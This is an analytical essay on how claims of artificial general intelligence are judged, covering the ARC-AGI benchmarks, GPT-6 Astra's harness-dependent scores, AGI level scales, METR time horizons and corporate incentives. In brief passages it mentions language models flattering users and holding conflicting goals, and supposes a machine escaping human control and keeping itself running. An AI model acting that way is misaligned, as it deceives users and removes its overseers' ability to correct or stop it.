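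A cruder version of the argument leaves out the research and the early preparation. It holds that there is nothing to worry about yet, because only general AI could be dangerous and all existing AI is narrow. Even if all existing AI is narrow, it can still be dangerous. The Council itself discussed three problems that can occur without general AI: unfair decisions about people, accidents with automated vehicles, and image classifiers that identify an object in random noise with high confidence.

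*Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by Artificial Intelligence* (El Louadi and Ben Romdhane, 2025) classifies generative AI, including language models, as narrow AI but still takes its harms seriously. The faults it lists include invented facts, biased answers, flattery of users and goals that may conflict with human ones. In May 2025, for example, American librarians noticed more requests for books that AI systems had made up and newspapers had included in summer reading lists.

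An AI system can pose greater dangers without being general. A program that helped someone design a poison would be just as dangerous if it could do nothing else. The danger would depend on how well it did that task and who could use it, so a regulator who asked only whether it was narrow would learn little about the risk.

Breadth matters for some risks. A machine that escaped human control and kept itself running would need to handle many kinds of obstacles, which a chess program could not do. El Louadi and Ben Romdhane similarly argue against predictions of human extinction on the grounds that no existing design has shown it can improve itself autonomously. This is a better argument than an appeal to the label because it is about a specific missing ability, which researchers can test for in each new system.

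The Council had also advised the government to monitor AI research around the world for early warning of important changes. To use such warnings, officials would have needed to decide beforehand which results would make them reconsider their 20-year estimate. One sensible choice would have been a single model that could translate, write programs and answer medical questions.

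## Claims that a system is general and how they were judged

GPT-4, a single model that OpenAI released in March 2023, could translate between languages, write working programs and pass medical examinations. Some researchers concluded that general AI had arrived or was beginning to arrive, and their critics had to explain what was still missing.

### GPT-4 and the argument from breadth

Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft Research tested an early version of GPT-4 before its public release. In *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* (2023), they wrote that one could reasonably view it as an early but still incomplete version of an AGI. They took their definition from a statement that 52 psychologists signed in 1994, which describes intelligence as a very general mental capability that includes reasoning, planning, abstract thought and learning quickly from experience.

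"Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence" tested GPT-4 on new tasks because the model's training text might have contained the answers to standard tests. The researchers asked it to prove in rhyming lines that there are infinitely many prime numbers. They also had it draw a unicorn by writing code for a diagram, then removed the horn from the code and asked the model to put it back, which it did. They admitted that this was an informal way to measure intelligence. GPT-4 also fell short of the 1994 definition of intelligence, they wrote, because it planned poorly and could not learn from experience beyond a single conversation.

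Marcus objected that OpenAI had not disclosed what text GPT-4 was trained on, so nobody outside the company could tell how new the tasks were to the model. Aguilera Briones writes that people largely agreed about what GPT-4 did and disagreed about whether it counted as general intelligence. That is true of much of the dispute, but Marcus raised a question of fact, which OpenAI could have helped to answer by publishing the data.

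In October 2023, Agüera y Arcas and Norvig made a bolder claim in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*. They compared the language models of the time to ENIAC, the 1945 computer now recognised as the first general-purpose electronic one, although any later machine outperforms it. According to Musser, they based their claim on the models' ability to do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Agüera y Arcas has since suggested that language is an "AGI-complete" task, because a model must learn a great deal about the world as well as grammar to predict the next word well, and a user can then ask anything of it.

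Musser points out that language and reasoning are separable in people, since someone who loses the ability to speak after a brain injury may still do mathematics and play chess. Agüera y Arcas answers that language models do not separate the two. His argument is better than the one for Winograd schemas because he infers general ability from the variety of things the models went on to do, not from a single test. But users can ask a model anything and still get poor answers, which weakens the claim that it is general. ENIAC would likewise have a weaker claim to be the first general-purpose computer if half its calculations had been wrong.

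In February 2026 *Nature* published *Does AI already have human-level intelligence? The evidence is clear*, a comment by Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks of the University of California San Diego. They argued that general intelligence requires enough breadth and depth, but not perfection or mastery of every subject, because no human has either. Their evidence included an experiment in which judges who conversed with a person and with the model GPT-4.5 took the model for the human 73 percent of the time. They concluded that AGI exists by any reasonable standard, including Turing's.

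They deserve credit for applying the same standard to people and machines, but "enough" is vague. Aguilera Briones examined a similar claim, that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Using evidence from 2024 and 2025, he found that the claim held only under definitions based on performance. It did not hold under definitions based on efficient learning or those that compare a system's whole profile of abilities with a person's, and it could not be judged under economic definitions without evidence that machines were replacing workers.

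### The ARC puzzles and what a solution would show

Chollet's ARC puzzles are a better case because he and his colleagues wrote down what a solution would mean before any machine found one. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a technical report on the contest built around the puzzles, describes the original set. Each puzzle shows at least two pairs of coloured grids, and usually about three. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, such as filling in every closed shape, then apply it to a new grid. The set was called ARC until its makers added "AGI" to the name to avoid confusion with other benchmarks.

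In 2019 Chollet wrote that if a program could solve the puzzles in his ARC test as well as people do, users could teach it a wide range of everyday tasks from a handful of demonstrations. This was an ambitious claim, but he did not say the program would be an AGI. In December 2024 OpenAI's model o3 scored 87.5 percent using a very large amount of computing power. Chollet wrote that passing the test did not amount to achieving AGI and that he did not think o3 was AGI. He predicted that o3 might score below 30 percent on the next version of the test, which was already in preparation. In April 2025 it scored about 3 percent on that version.

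On the same occasion, he also wrote that we will know AGI is here when it becomes impossible to create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI.

ARC-AGI-2 came out in March 2025 with harder puzzles of the same type. Willison (2025) quotes Greg Kamradt, who runs the ARC Prize Foundation with Chollet and Mike Knoop, as saying that at least two people had solved each puzzle within two attempts. Language models alone scored zero, and systems trained to reason at length got single-digit scores.

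In *ARC-AGI-3*, Henry, Wexler and colleagues (2026) presented the third version, which replaces the grids with small turn-based games. Players get no instructions, rules or stated goal, and must work out what each move does and what counts as winning by playing. Later levels build on what the player learned in earlier ones. When the foundation launched the games in March 2026, it reported that humans scored 100 percent and the best AI 0.26 percent (ARC Prize, 2026).

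ARC Prize keeps a public list of results, from which the last column of this table comes.

| Version | Launch | Early AI result | Best listed result by 20 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | 0% (GPT-3, 2020) | 98.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | Single figures | 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | 0.26% | 100% |

The human score of 100 percent means that people could solve every game, not that each person solved them all. On ARC-AGI-2, the average member of the public scored about 60 percent, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 scored 92.5 percent in July 2026. If the standard is one ordinary adult, machines had already passed it on that version.

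### Astra's two scores

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. The launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, said that the model "saturates" ARC-AGI-3 with a score of 99.9 percent. The same day, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores, 99.9 percent and 62.7 percent.

The difference comes from the harness, the software that connects a model to the game. In the standard harness, used for every company's models, Astra can carry forward only the notes it writes down. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations to fit in the model's context window. Neither harness contains hints about the games. Astra scored higher with the adapter, and the full run cost about $19,000, compared with about $26,000 with the standard harness.

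Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, points out that with the adapter Astra scored 96.7 percent even when testers set its reasoning effort to "none", 34 points above its best score of 62.7 percent in the standard harness. She also corrects a widespread comparison, repeated on her own site, between Astra's 99.9 percent and the 7.8 percent of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had the adapter and Sol was tested in the standard harness, so the fair comparison is between Sol's 7.8 percent and Astra's 62.7 percent.

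That is still an eightfold rise, so her headline is too strong. OpenAI had argued in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), that Sol did badly partly because it kept losing track of its earlier reasoning. Tripling Sol's 7.8 percent would give about 23 percent, far below 99.9 percent. The adapter helped both models, but Astra made far better use of it.

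The adapter is closer than the standard harness to the conditions of the human players, because a person playing one of these games remembers what they were thinking a move ago. If we wiped their memory after every turn and left them only a notepad, most people would do worse, but we would not say that they had become less intelligent. The standard harness, however, lets a critic compare models from several companies without wondering whose software helped most. Kriuk, who measures narrowness by how much people must adapt a system, would count the choice of harness as a human setting, but it is one setting for all the games.

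Astra also used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 percent of levels. ARC Prize found that it turned an unfamiliar game into a compact set of logical rules and invented its own shorthand to track the position and plan moves. By November the result was no longer unusual, as ARC Prize's list shows Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.1 percent and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7 percent.

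### Consistency or retreat

The foundation responded by warning that saturating ARC-AGI-3 does not prove AGI, according to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). The history of chess and the Winograd schemas gives reason to be suspicious when a test's makers play down its importance after a machine has passed it.

Before Astra, Lukas Donkers, the first game developer hired to work on ARC-AGI-3, told the newsletter Push to Talk that saturating the test would not mean AGI, but that as long as it stood unsolved "you can be very confident that we don't have AGI". Chollet had also warned in 2024 that solving the first version would not mean AGI. He later changed his AGI forecast, which he would have had no reason to do if he were only protecting a category. According to Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026) ("GPT-6 Astra scrambles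 benchmarks but speeds up AGI forecast"), he said that progress was twice as fast as he had expected and moved his forecast closer.

The results of the foundation's own contest support the warning. In *ARC Prize 2026*, Faisal (2026) reports that four teams passed 85 percent on ARC-AGI-2 and that the winner reached 91.25 percent, compared with 24 percent for the best entry a year earlier. The winning teams wrote their programs for this contest, and the programs can run offline. Nobody claims that these programs are general, so a high score on ARC-AGI-2 is possible without general intelligence.

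The foundation's publicity was less careful than its warnings. Its website, ARC Prize, called it "The North Star to AGI" and described the benchmark as a measure of general intelligence. In April 2026 the foundation released *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, which gave the results of 458 people who had tried the new games. It stated in the announcement that we did not yet have AGI and added, "This dataset is the receipt." A reader could easily have taken this to mean that AGI would arrive when AI systems matched people on the games.

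Donkers's claim about failure is also weaker than it sounds. In one game, no leading model got past the first level in the official harness, yet Sol solved all six levels once OpenAI let it keep its reasoning. Some of the failures in the spring therefore came partly from models forgetting what they were doing, not only from an inability to learn. A general system that remembered little between turns could have failed the test too.

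On balance this was consistent, though loosely advertised. The more serious problem is that Chollet fixed his condition for recognising AGI in advance but didn't say how long people must search without finding a task that is easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. As things stand, the foundation can always design another test. Even so, such tasks have become harder to find. The first version of the test lasted about five years before a model scored above 85 percent, the second under 16 months, and the third just over five months.

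ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Astra meets the efficiency requirement on these games if efficiency is measured in moves. But the games provide little evidence about whether it can acquire any skill a human can, and counting moves leaves out everything Astra had to read before it played.

### "We're there"

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, closed the launch of Astra with the words "Welcome to the AGI era". Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, observes that this is a claim about history. The first smartphone began the smartphone era though it lacked features of later phones, and Brockman may have meant that people would later see Astra as the start of the AGI era.

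He was more direct in an interview published the next day, saying he personally thought "we're there". According to 卜, in *OpenAI总裁：Astra是首个“在10万块GPU上训练的模型”，跨越了“应用门槛”* ("OpenAI's president: Astra is the first 'model trained on 100,000 GPUs' and has crossed the 'application threshold'"), he also said that the previous model, Astra or the next one might be the one to cross the threshold most people have in mind. No test of Astra could refute that claim, because if Astra did poorly, the next model could still be the one to cross the threshold.

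Revell (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*, reported a plainer statement by Huang, whose company makes the chips OpenAI used to train Astra. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* notes that he had made the same announcement earlier in the year, based on the popularity of AI agents.

The AGI Society, which runs the conferences that grew out of Goertzel's movement, noted that neither man had named a definition, a test or a threshold. OpenAI's charter does define AGI, as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. The company also has a test, GDPval, which gives models tasks from real occupations. But according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026), it published no GDPval result for Astra, so its president announced the AGI era without a published check against the company's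 own standard.

Broad comparisons gave no clear sign that Astra had crossed a threshold either. Pixel Magazine reports that Astra ranked first on an index of more than 50 benchmarks compiled by the research group Epoch AI. Another tester, Artificial Analysis, gave it 61 points, the same as GPT-5.6 Sol and five fewer than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Anyone who calls Astra an AGI because of its general ability would have to call these two models AGIs as well or explain why they are not.

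Marcus replied within hours, in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026). He found the model impressive, and was delighted that it built symbolic models of the games, because he had argued for nearly a decade that AI needed such models. But he denied that success on ARC-AGI proves AGI, despite the test's name. He wanted to know how robust the new ability was, and expected Astra to have many problems with open-ended real-world tasks. Astra's users could check this forecast. He called his whole assessment very tentative.

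Joscha Bach, another of the early AGI researchers, told Musser that a truly intelligent system would not need to consume the whole internet. It would have read far less than we have and would learn and reason "much better than us". The complaint about data is serious and matches Chollet's view that skill gained from huge amounts of training tells us little about intelligence. But people fail the rest of Bach's standard by definition, because it requires learning and reasoning much better than people do, so he seems to have been describing superintelligence.

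Goertzel, who had been using Astra in his work, told Musser that it was faster than he was but did nothing he could not do himself, and that it still lacked a creative spark. The comparison with himself is an odd reason to withhold the label, because a machine that could do whatever an accomplished researcher can do, only faster, would satisfy most definitions of human-level AI. His objection must therefore depend on the creative spark, and he would need to say what work would show one. He could answer the charge that he was defending human uniqueness, because he has spent decades trying to build human-level AI and regards the human level as an arbitrary point.

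### The AGI Society's comparison and the ten tasks

A week after the launch, the AGI Society compared Astra with tests that researchers had proposed for AGI. It found many candidates but no generally accepted test. Its list includes Turing's imitation game, Wozniak's coffee test, a robot that enrols at a university, and an employment test in which machines have to do ordinary jobs. The society had evidence only from earlier GPT models for the imitation game and for the Lovelace test, in which a machine has to produce something that its designers cannot explain by how they built it. Other abilities on the list had not been tested directly on Astra.

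Astra's published scores were uneven. It scored 97.6 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, but 41.4 percent on AutomationBench and 59.3 percent on Agents' Last Exam, two tests of practical work. These scores alone do not show whether Astra is general, because benchmark designers choose how hard their tests are. People's scores would also be uneven, and hardly anyone would score above zero on the mathematics.

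The society also warned against crediting one system with another's results. OpenAI announced its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem within days of Brockman's and Huang's statements, but an internal model more capable than Astra found the proof. Astra only helped to put it into a form that a computer could check. We can learn a lot about OpenAI's research from the proof, but rather less about Astra, the model Brockman had linked to the AGI era. Supporters of a claim that one system is general cannot use the best results of several systems as evidence.

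The society's table also contains a criterion that Marcus himself helped to set. In December 2024 he and Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, made a bet on ten tasks that AI might be able to do by the end of 2027. They agreed that doing eight would be strong evidence of generality. The tasks included these:

- following the plot of a new film and knowing when to laugh
- mastering almost any new video game within minutes or hours
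- writing persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases
- producing more than 10,000 lines of reliable code from a description in ordinary language
- turning any proof in the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check

Three of the remaining tasks were to write books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, write a screenplay worthy of an Oscar and make a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize, all with little or no human help.

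Marcus had said what would be enough, despite complaints that he never does. He and an opponent chose the tasks nearly two years before Astra, and he had money at stake. On launch day he wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of them. His claim was already becoming hard to defend for the proof task, since Astra's work on Navier–Stokes was an example of it, although "any proof" means much more than one. ARC-AGI-3 resembles the video game task, but its games are far smaller than commercial ones.

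The criterion is much stricter than it looks. Only seven of the ten tasks are below the level of a major prize, so a system that does eight must do at least one thing that wins people a Pulitzer, an Oscar or a Nobel. Very few people could pass, so passing would be good evidence that a system is general, but a system that failed would not necessarily be narrow. The judges may also face hard decisions, such as whether a proof of the Riemann hypothesis counts as a Nobel-level discovery when there is no Nobel Prize for mathematics, and whether months of guidance from Alpöge count as "little" human help.

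### Companies that gain from the higher label

For most of the history of AI, the people accused of bias were those who declined to call a system strong or general. Musser observes that the leading companies now try to erase the line between people and machines. A company that sells models, or the chips they run on, can expect an announcement of AGI to impress customers and investors.

In *The Myth of AGI* (2025), the sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender call "AGI" a vague term that mostly serves the interests of the people who use it. They note that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, admitted he had no one-sentence definition of AGI while his company was trying to build it. They think the term is meant to inspire awe, as "AI" did before marketers overused it.

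A claim can be true even if the person making it stands to gain from it. Aguilera Briones compares an AI company's definition of AGI to a safety standard written by the firm it regulates. The standard may be technically sound, but people have good reason to want someone else to check it. The same caution applies to critics who have built a reputation on saying AGI is far away, though they rarely have as much money at stake.

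For several years, OpenAI also had a contractual reason to care whether its systems counted as AGI. In its 2023 account of its corporate structure, the company said that its board would determine when it had attained AGI, as defined in its charter. Microsoft, its largest investor, held a licence only to technology that came before that point. OpenAI's board could therefore have denied Microsoft access to its most valuable systems by declaring AGI, which gave Microsoft a strong reason to call the same systems narrow.

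The charter's definition was too loose for a contract worth billions of dollars. Hanna and Bender mention a leaked agreement in which the two companies used a much more precise measure, whether a system could generate $100 billion in profit. Profit is easy to verify, but it has almost nothing to do with intelligence. A narrow system could pass by placing advertisements well enough, while a highly intelligent system would fail if its owners gave it away.

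Under new terms that Microsoft and OpenAI announced on 28 October 2025, an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft's rights to models and products would run until 2032 and would include models built after AGI. Its share of OpenAI's revenue would end when the panel confirmed AGI, and its rights to confidential research methods would end then or in 2030, whichever came first. The new terms took the decision away from OpenAI, which stood to gain from it, but the announcement did not say what test the panel would apply.

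No panel ever had to rule on a declaration of AGI. In April 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft announced that OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would continue until 2030, subject to a cap, whatever progress OpenAI's technology made. Microsoft would keep its licence until 2032, and a declaration of AGI would no longer affect what either company owed the other.

So when Brockman said five months later that "we're there", he was not trying to escape a contract, which removes one reason to distrust him. But nobody had to verify his claim either. Between October 2025 and April 2026, a panel of experts would have reviewed any formal declaration of AGI by OpenAI, and a great deal of money would have depended on their answer.

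### Contested from the start, or vague up close

Aguilera Briones uses the philosopher W. B. Gallie's 1956 idea of "essentially contested concepts", such as art and democracy, to explain why better evidence did not bring people closer to agreement. People who call a country a democracy are praising it as well as describing it, and they disagree about which features of democracy matter most, so they can know the same facts about a country and still argue about whether the word applies. Aguilera Briones thinks "intelligence" is partly like this, and predicts that evidence about what machines can do will not, on its own, end the argument over AGI.

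The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving has offered a different comparison, likening AGI to the destination of a road trip. From far away, the destination is a single point on the map, and everyone in the car knows where they are going. As they get closer, the point spreads out into suburbs, and they may disagree about when they have arrived. On this view, AGI was a clear enough idea while it was far away, and became vague only because machines came near it.

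If AGI is like a city, the argument should die down as systems improve, because nobody standing in the main square doubts that they are in the city. If it is like democracy, people will keep arguing even about systems that can do far more than today's.

Irving's comparison explains the timing better. People already meant different things by AGI when the term was new, but the differences hardly mattered then because Deep Blue met none of the proposed definitions. They started to matter with GPT-4, which had the breadth some people wanted but lacked the reliability or lasting memory that others wanted. Several of these disagreements could well fade. If a future model learns new jobs as quickly as people do and remembers them, Bach and Chollet will have much less to object to.

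But the comparison assumes that everyone in the car has the same destination, and critics judge AGI by different standards. Some measure it by economic value and others by efficient learning, although a system that improves in every respect may eventually meet both standards. Some of the people who withhold the label are asking Searle's question, whether the machine has a mind, and scores on games or mathematics tests don't help answer it.

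## Scales and profiles in place of a two-way split

Several researchers have tried to avoid arguing over whether a system is narrow or general by measuring how broad it is, how well it performs or how long a task it can finish. Kriuk's index of adaptivity is one such measure. People can still disagree about a measure, but whoever proposes one has to say what would raise a system's score, whereas people who call a system "only narrow" often don't say what would change their assessment.

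### Levels of AGI

*Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) borrowed the idea of levels from the scale engineers use for self-driving cars. Its grid has levels of performance as rows and "narrow" and "general" as columns. From the second level up, it compares a system only with adults who have the skill in question, so it would compare a program that writes English with people fluent in English.

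| Level | Standard | Narrow systems | General systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software | Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | SHRDLU, Winograd's early language program | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | At least the median skilled adult | Siri, Watson | None in 2023 |
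| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None in 2023 |
| 4: Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None in 2023 |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaZero, AlphaFold (which predicts the shapes of proteins) | None in 2023 |

A general system's level is the one it reaches on most non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. One success therefore cannot raise that level, but it can still be rated on the grid as narrow AI. Morris and colleagues list the language models of 2023 twice, as Emerging AGI and as Competent Narrow AI for the tasks they did well. Someone could likewise call a model superhuman at proving theorems and leave its general level open.

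The grid also makes some disputes easier to settle. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's claim that AGI had already arrived fits the Emerging level, while the definition in OpenAI's charter is closer to Virtuoso. People who argued in 2023 about whether ChatGPT was AGI could have agreed on its level and found that they were using "AGI" to mean different levels.

The requirements for moving a system up a row are less clear. Morris and colleagues say that testers can assume a system has reached a level if it passes the majority of a broad set of tasks. In a footnote, they expect the required share to be very high, though probably not 100 percent. They also say that testers can show a system has not reached a level by finding just several tasks that people can typically do but the system cannot. A system that passed 80 tasks out of 100 would qualify under the majority rule but fail under this one. Morris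 and colleagues call the right share an open question and offer no benchmark, so a critic could withhold the label "Competent AGI" for a long time without breaking any of their rules.

A system's level can also depend on who is using it. "Levels of AGI" rated the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert because it drew better than most people, but said it might be only Competent in practice, since most users could not write prompts good enough to get its best images. The two scores for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 raised the same problem.

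The grid has six levels of performance but only two of breadth. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel criticised it for still treating generality as a binary property. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), they replaced the two columns with five levels of generality, based on the range of tasks a system has mastered. This correction is fair, because the original grid would put a program that could do everything a bookkeeper does in the same column as a spam filter.

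### Ten abilities and their average

*A Definition of AGI*, by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and 32 co-authors, replaces the two-way split with a profile of ten abilities. It defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. The list of abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by studying how people's scores on different mental tests correlate. Each ability is worth 10 points, and a system must score all 100 to count as AGI.

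| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Many of the questions are easy for people, such as whether making a sandwich takes longer than baking bread. To test memory storage, an examiner might tell the system a story and later ask for the gist, or correct it once and see whether it remembers the correction. Both models scored zero on memory storage, the ability a critic would test by teaching a model one job after another for a year.

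A new success can raise the score only in an ability where the system still has points to gain. GPT-5 already had all ten points for mathematics in 2025, so a later model that proved the Riemann hypothesis would get no more for it than GPT-5 got for algebra and calculus. In effect, this discounts the proof, but the definition came out a year before the proof, and its standard is a well-educated adult, who cannot prove the Riemann hypothesis either. Marcus and Eric Schmidt are both among the 33 authors, so they could agree on what AGI would be even though Marcus dismissed Schmidt's forecast of how soon machines would do mathematics.

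The total can mislead readers about systems that have not reached 100. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that averaging abilities can let exceptional performance in one hide the complete absence of another. A future model with full marks for everything except memory storage, where it still had zero, would score 90. So would a model with nine points for every ability. Despite the equal scores, the second model would fall only slightly short in each ability, while the first would remember nothing from the day before.

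One remedy is to use the geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores. The second model would still get nine out of ten, but the first would get zero because one of its scores is zero. However, GPT-4 and GPT-5 would also get zero, which would hide the progress between them. A well-educated adult who was born deaf would get zero for auditory processing and therefore zero overall, although she clearly has general intelligence. Even with the ordinary average, she could not reach 100. No way of combining the scores into a single number gives sensible results for both her and the forgetful model, so it is better to read the profile.

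### How long a task a model can finish

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, measures their ability in working time, a unit most people already understand. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the "50% time horizon". Researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, then have a model attempt the same tasks and fit a curve relating its chance of success to how long each task took the people. The model's horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 percent. This length refers to the time people take, and the model may finish much sooner.

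In 2025 OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes, and the horizons of the best models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that by November 2026 horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. On new, harder tasks with checkable answers, public models had horizons of up to 27 hours, more than three working days.

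In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed the trend to allow for uncertainty in the human times, which METR had treated as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the people METR timed were unusually fast or slow, so a horizon of 27 hours might really be 12 or 62. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that the same proportional increase in horizon is not always equally hard to achieve. For AI, two-minute and 30-minute tasks differ little in difficulty, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

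A time horizon does not measure how broad a model's abilities are. If the tasks were all chess games that take a grandmaster five hours, a program that won half of them against grandmasters would have a five-hour horizon, even if it could not play draughts. METR's own tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR states in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that a model with a two-hour horizon cannot do every intellectual task that takes a person two hours. It found that horizons in other fields grew at similar rates but differed in length, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude.

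The tasks also tend to be self-contained. METR (2026) points out that most jobs that take people months involve working with others, so it is hard to say what a model with a horizon of several years could do.

METR has begun to test work that is harder to grade. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. For now, the results give Marcus some support in his disagreement with Yudkowsky about how far success in mathematics will carry over, though models could overtake people on both tasks within a year.

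A new success can always lengthen a time horizon. But METR has not said that any particular length would amount to general intelligence, so nobody can use the horizon alone to announce AGI or to rule it out.

### Right once and right every time

A model with a 27-hour horizon fails half of the tasks of that length. For many jobs, an employer would rather know the length of tasks the model can complete almost every time, but this is hard to measure. METR estimates that measuring a 99 percent horizon would require about 300 highly varied tasks in each band of task length, with far fewer than 1 percent of them faulty. If 2 percent were faulty, even a perfect model might score only 98 percent, and its measured 99 percent horizon would be zero.

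Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, measured reliability on easy questions instead. They collected model mistakes that people had shared on social media after new releases, sorted them by the skill involved, and wrote new questions that anyone should be able to answer without special knowledge. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of the mugs at the front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. They kept a question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. The final exam has 544 questions in groups of four close variants.

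The five best of the 18 models tested answered 96 to 98 percent of questions correctly on a single try. When Kelly and colleagues required a model to be consistently right across repeated tries and all the variants in a group, the average for those five fell to 86 percent. For the weakest of the 18, the gap between answering correctly at least once and answering correctly every time was 80 percentage points.

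Some of the fall is arithmetic. If a model has a 97 percent chance of answering each question correctly and its mistakes are random, it will get four in a row right about 89 percent of the time (0.97⁴ ≈ 0.89). A person who is right 97 percent of the time would fail about as often. Testing whether inconsistency sets machines apart from people would require scoring people by the same rule.

Visual perception accounted for 73 percent of wrong answers, and giving models more time to reason helped much less with pictures than with text. GPT-5's profile in 2025 had shown the same weakness, with four points out of ten for vision. This breakdown is more informative than calling the models narrow or general. They miscount mugs, but the label "narrow" doesn't explain how the best of them solved every group of questions at least once within four tries. Even if that ability earns them the label "general",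 it would be unwise to let them count the stock in a warehouse unsupervised.

The exam is a poor guide to how often models fail in ordinary use, because its questions were chosen after a model had answered them incorrectly. But a new model could remove the exam's evidence of unreliability, at least for questions of this kind, by answering every variant correctly on every try.

### A ladder with no known top

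The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor measure generality by human effort. Their book *AI Snake Oil* (2024) describes the history of computing as a "ladder of generality". Machines that can do only one calculation are at the bottom. Programmable computers are next, followed by machine learning, in which people supply examples instead of writing rules. Models that people can direct in ordinary language are higher still. With each step up the ladder, people need less effort to get a computer to do a new task, and it can do more kinds of task.

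This is close to Kriuk's view that narrowness depends on how much people must adapt a system, but Narayanan and Kapoor apply the idea to whole methods, not single systems. Success at a hard task moves a method up the ladder only if it also took people less work to achieve. By this standard, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Alpöge spent months guiding, is weaker evidence of generality than the same proof would have been if it had taken only one instruction. Nobody knows how many rungs remain, so we cannot use the ladder to judge how far away AGI is.

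The 2025 essay *AGI is not a milestone* argued that no threshold of ability will bring sudden effects on the economy or on safety. It contrasted AGI with the first test of an atomic bomb, in July 1945, which was a milestone because everyone present could see that it had worked and its consequences followed within weeks. After an announcement of AGI, companies would still have to build products, reorganise work, train staff and satisfy regulators, which takes years or decades. If AGI were defined by its economic effects instead, people could recognise it only afterwards. In either case, the essay argued, businesses and governments would not learn from the announcement what to do next.

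Economists who study general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and computers, have reached similar conclusions. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel note that such a technology changes society only if, besides being general, it keeps improving, spreads throughout the economy and leads to further inventions.

The main exception may be AI research. A company that uses its own models to build better models does not have to wait for hospitals or law firms to adopt them. Newsroom America describes a heavily redacted METR study from November 2026 which claimed that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. If that feedback became strong enough, a threshold in this one ability could matter a great deal, and a lab could cross it with a system that nobody would call general. Narayanan and Kapoor would then be wrong that no threshold of ability has sudden effects, though their claim about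 AGI could still be true.

### The European Union's legal category

Lawmakers in the European Union needed a category that officials could apply without waiting for researchers to agree about intelligence. The AI Act of 2024 places duties on companies that supply a "general-purpose AI model", which it defines as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many other systems. The definition does not mention minds or human-level ability. Suppliers must, among other things, keep technical documentation, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training material.

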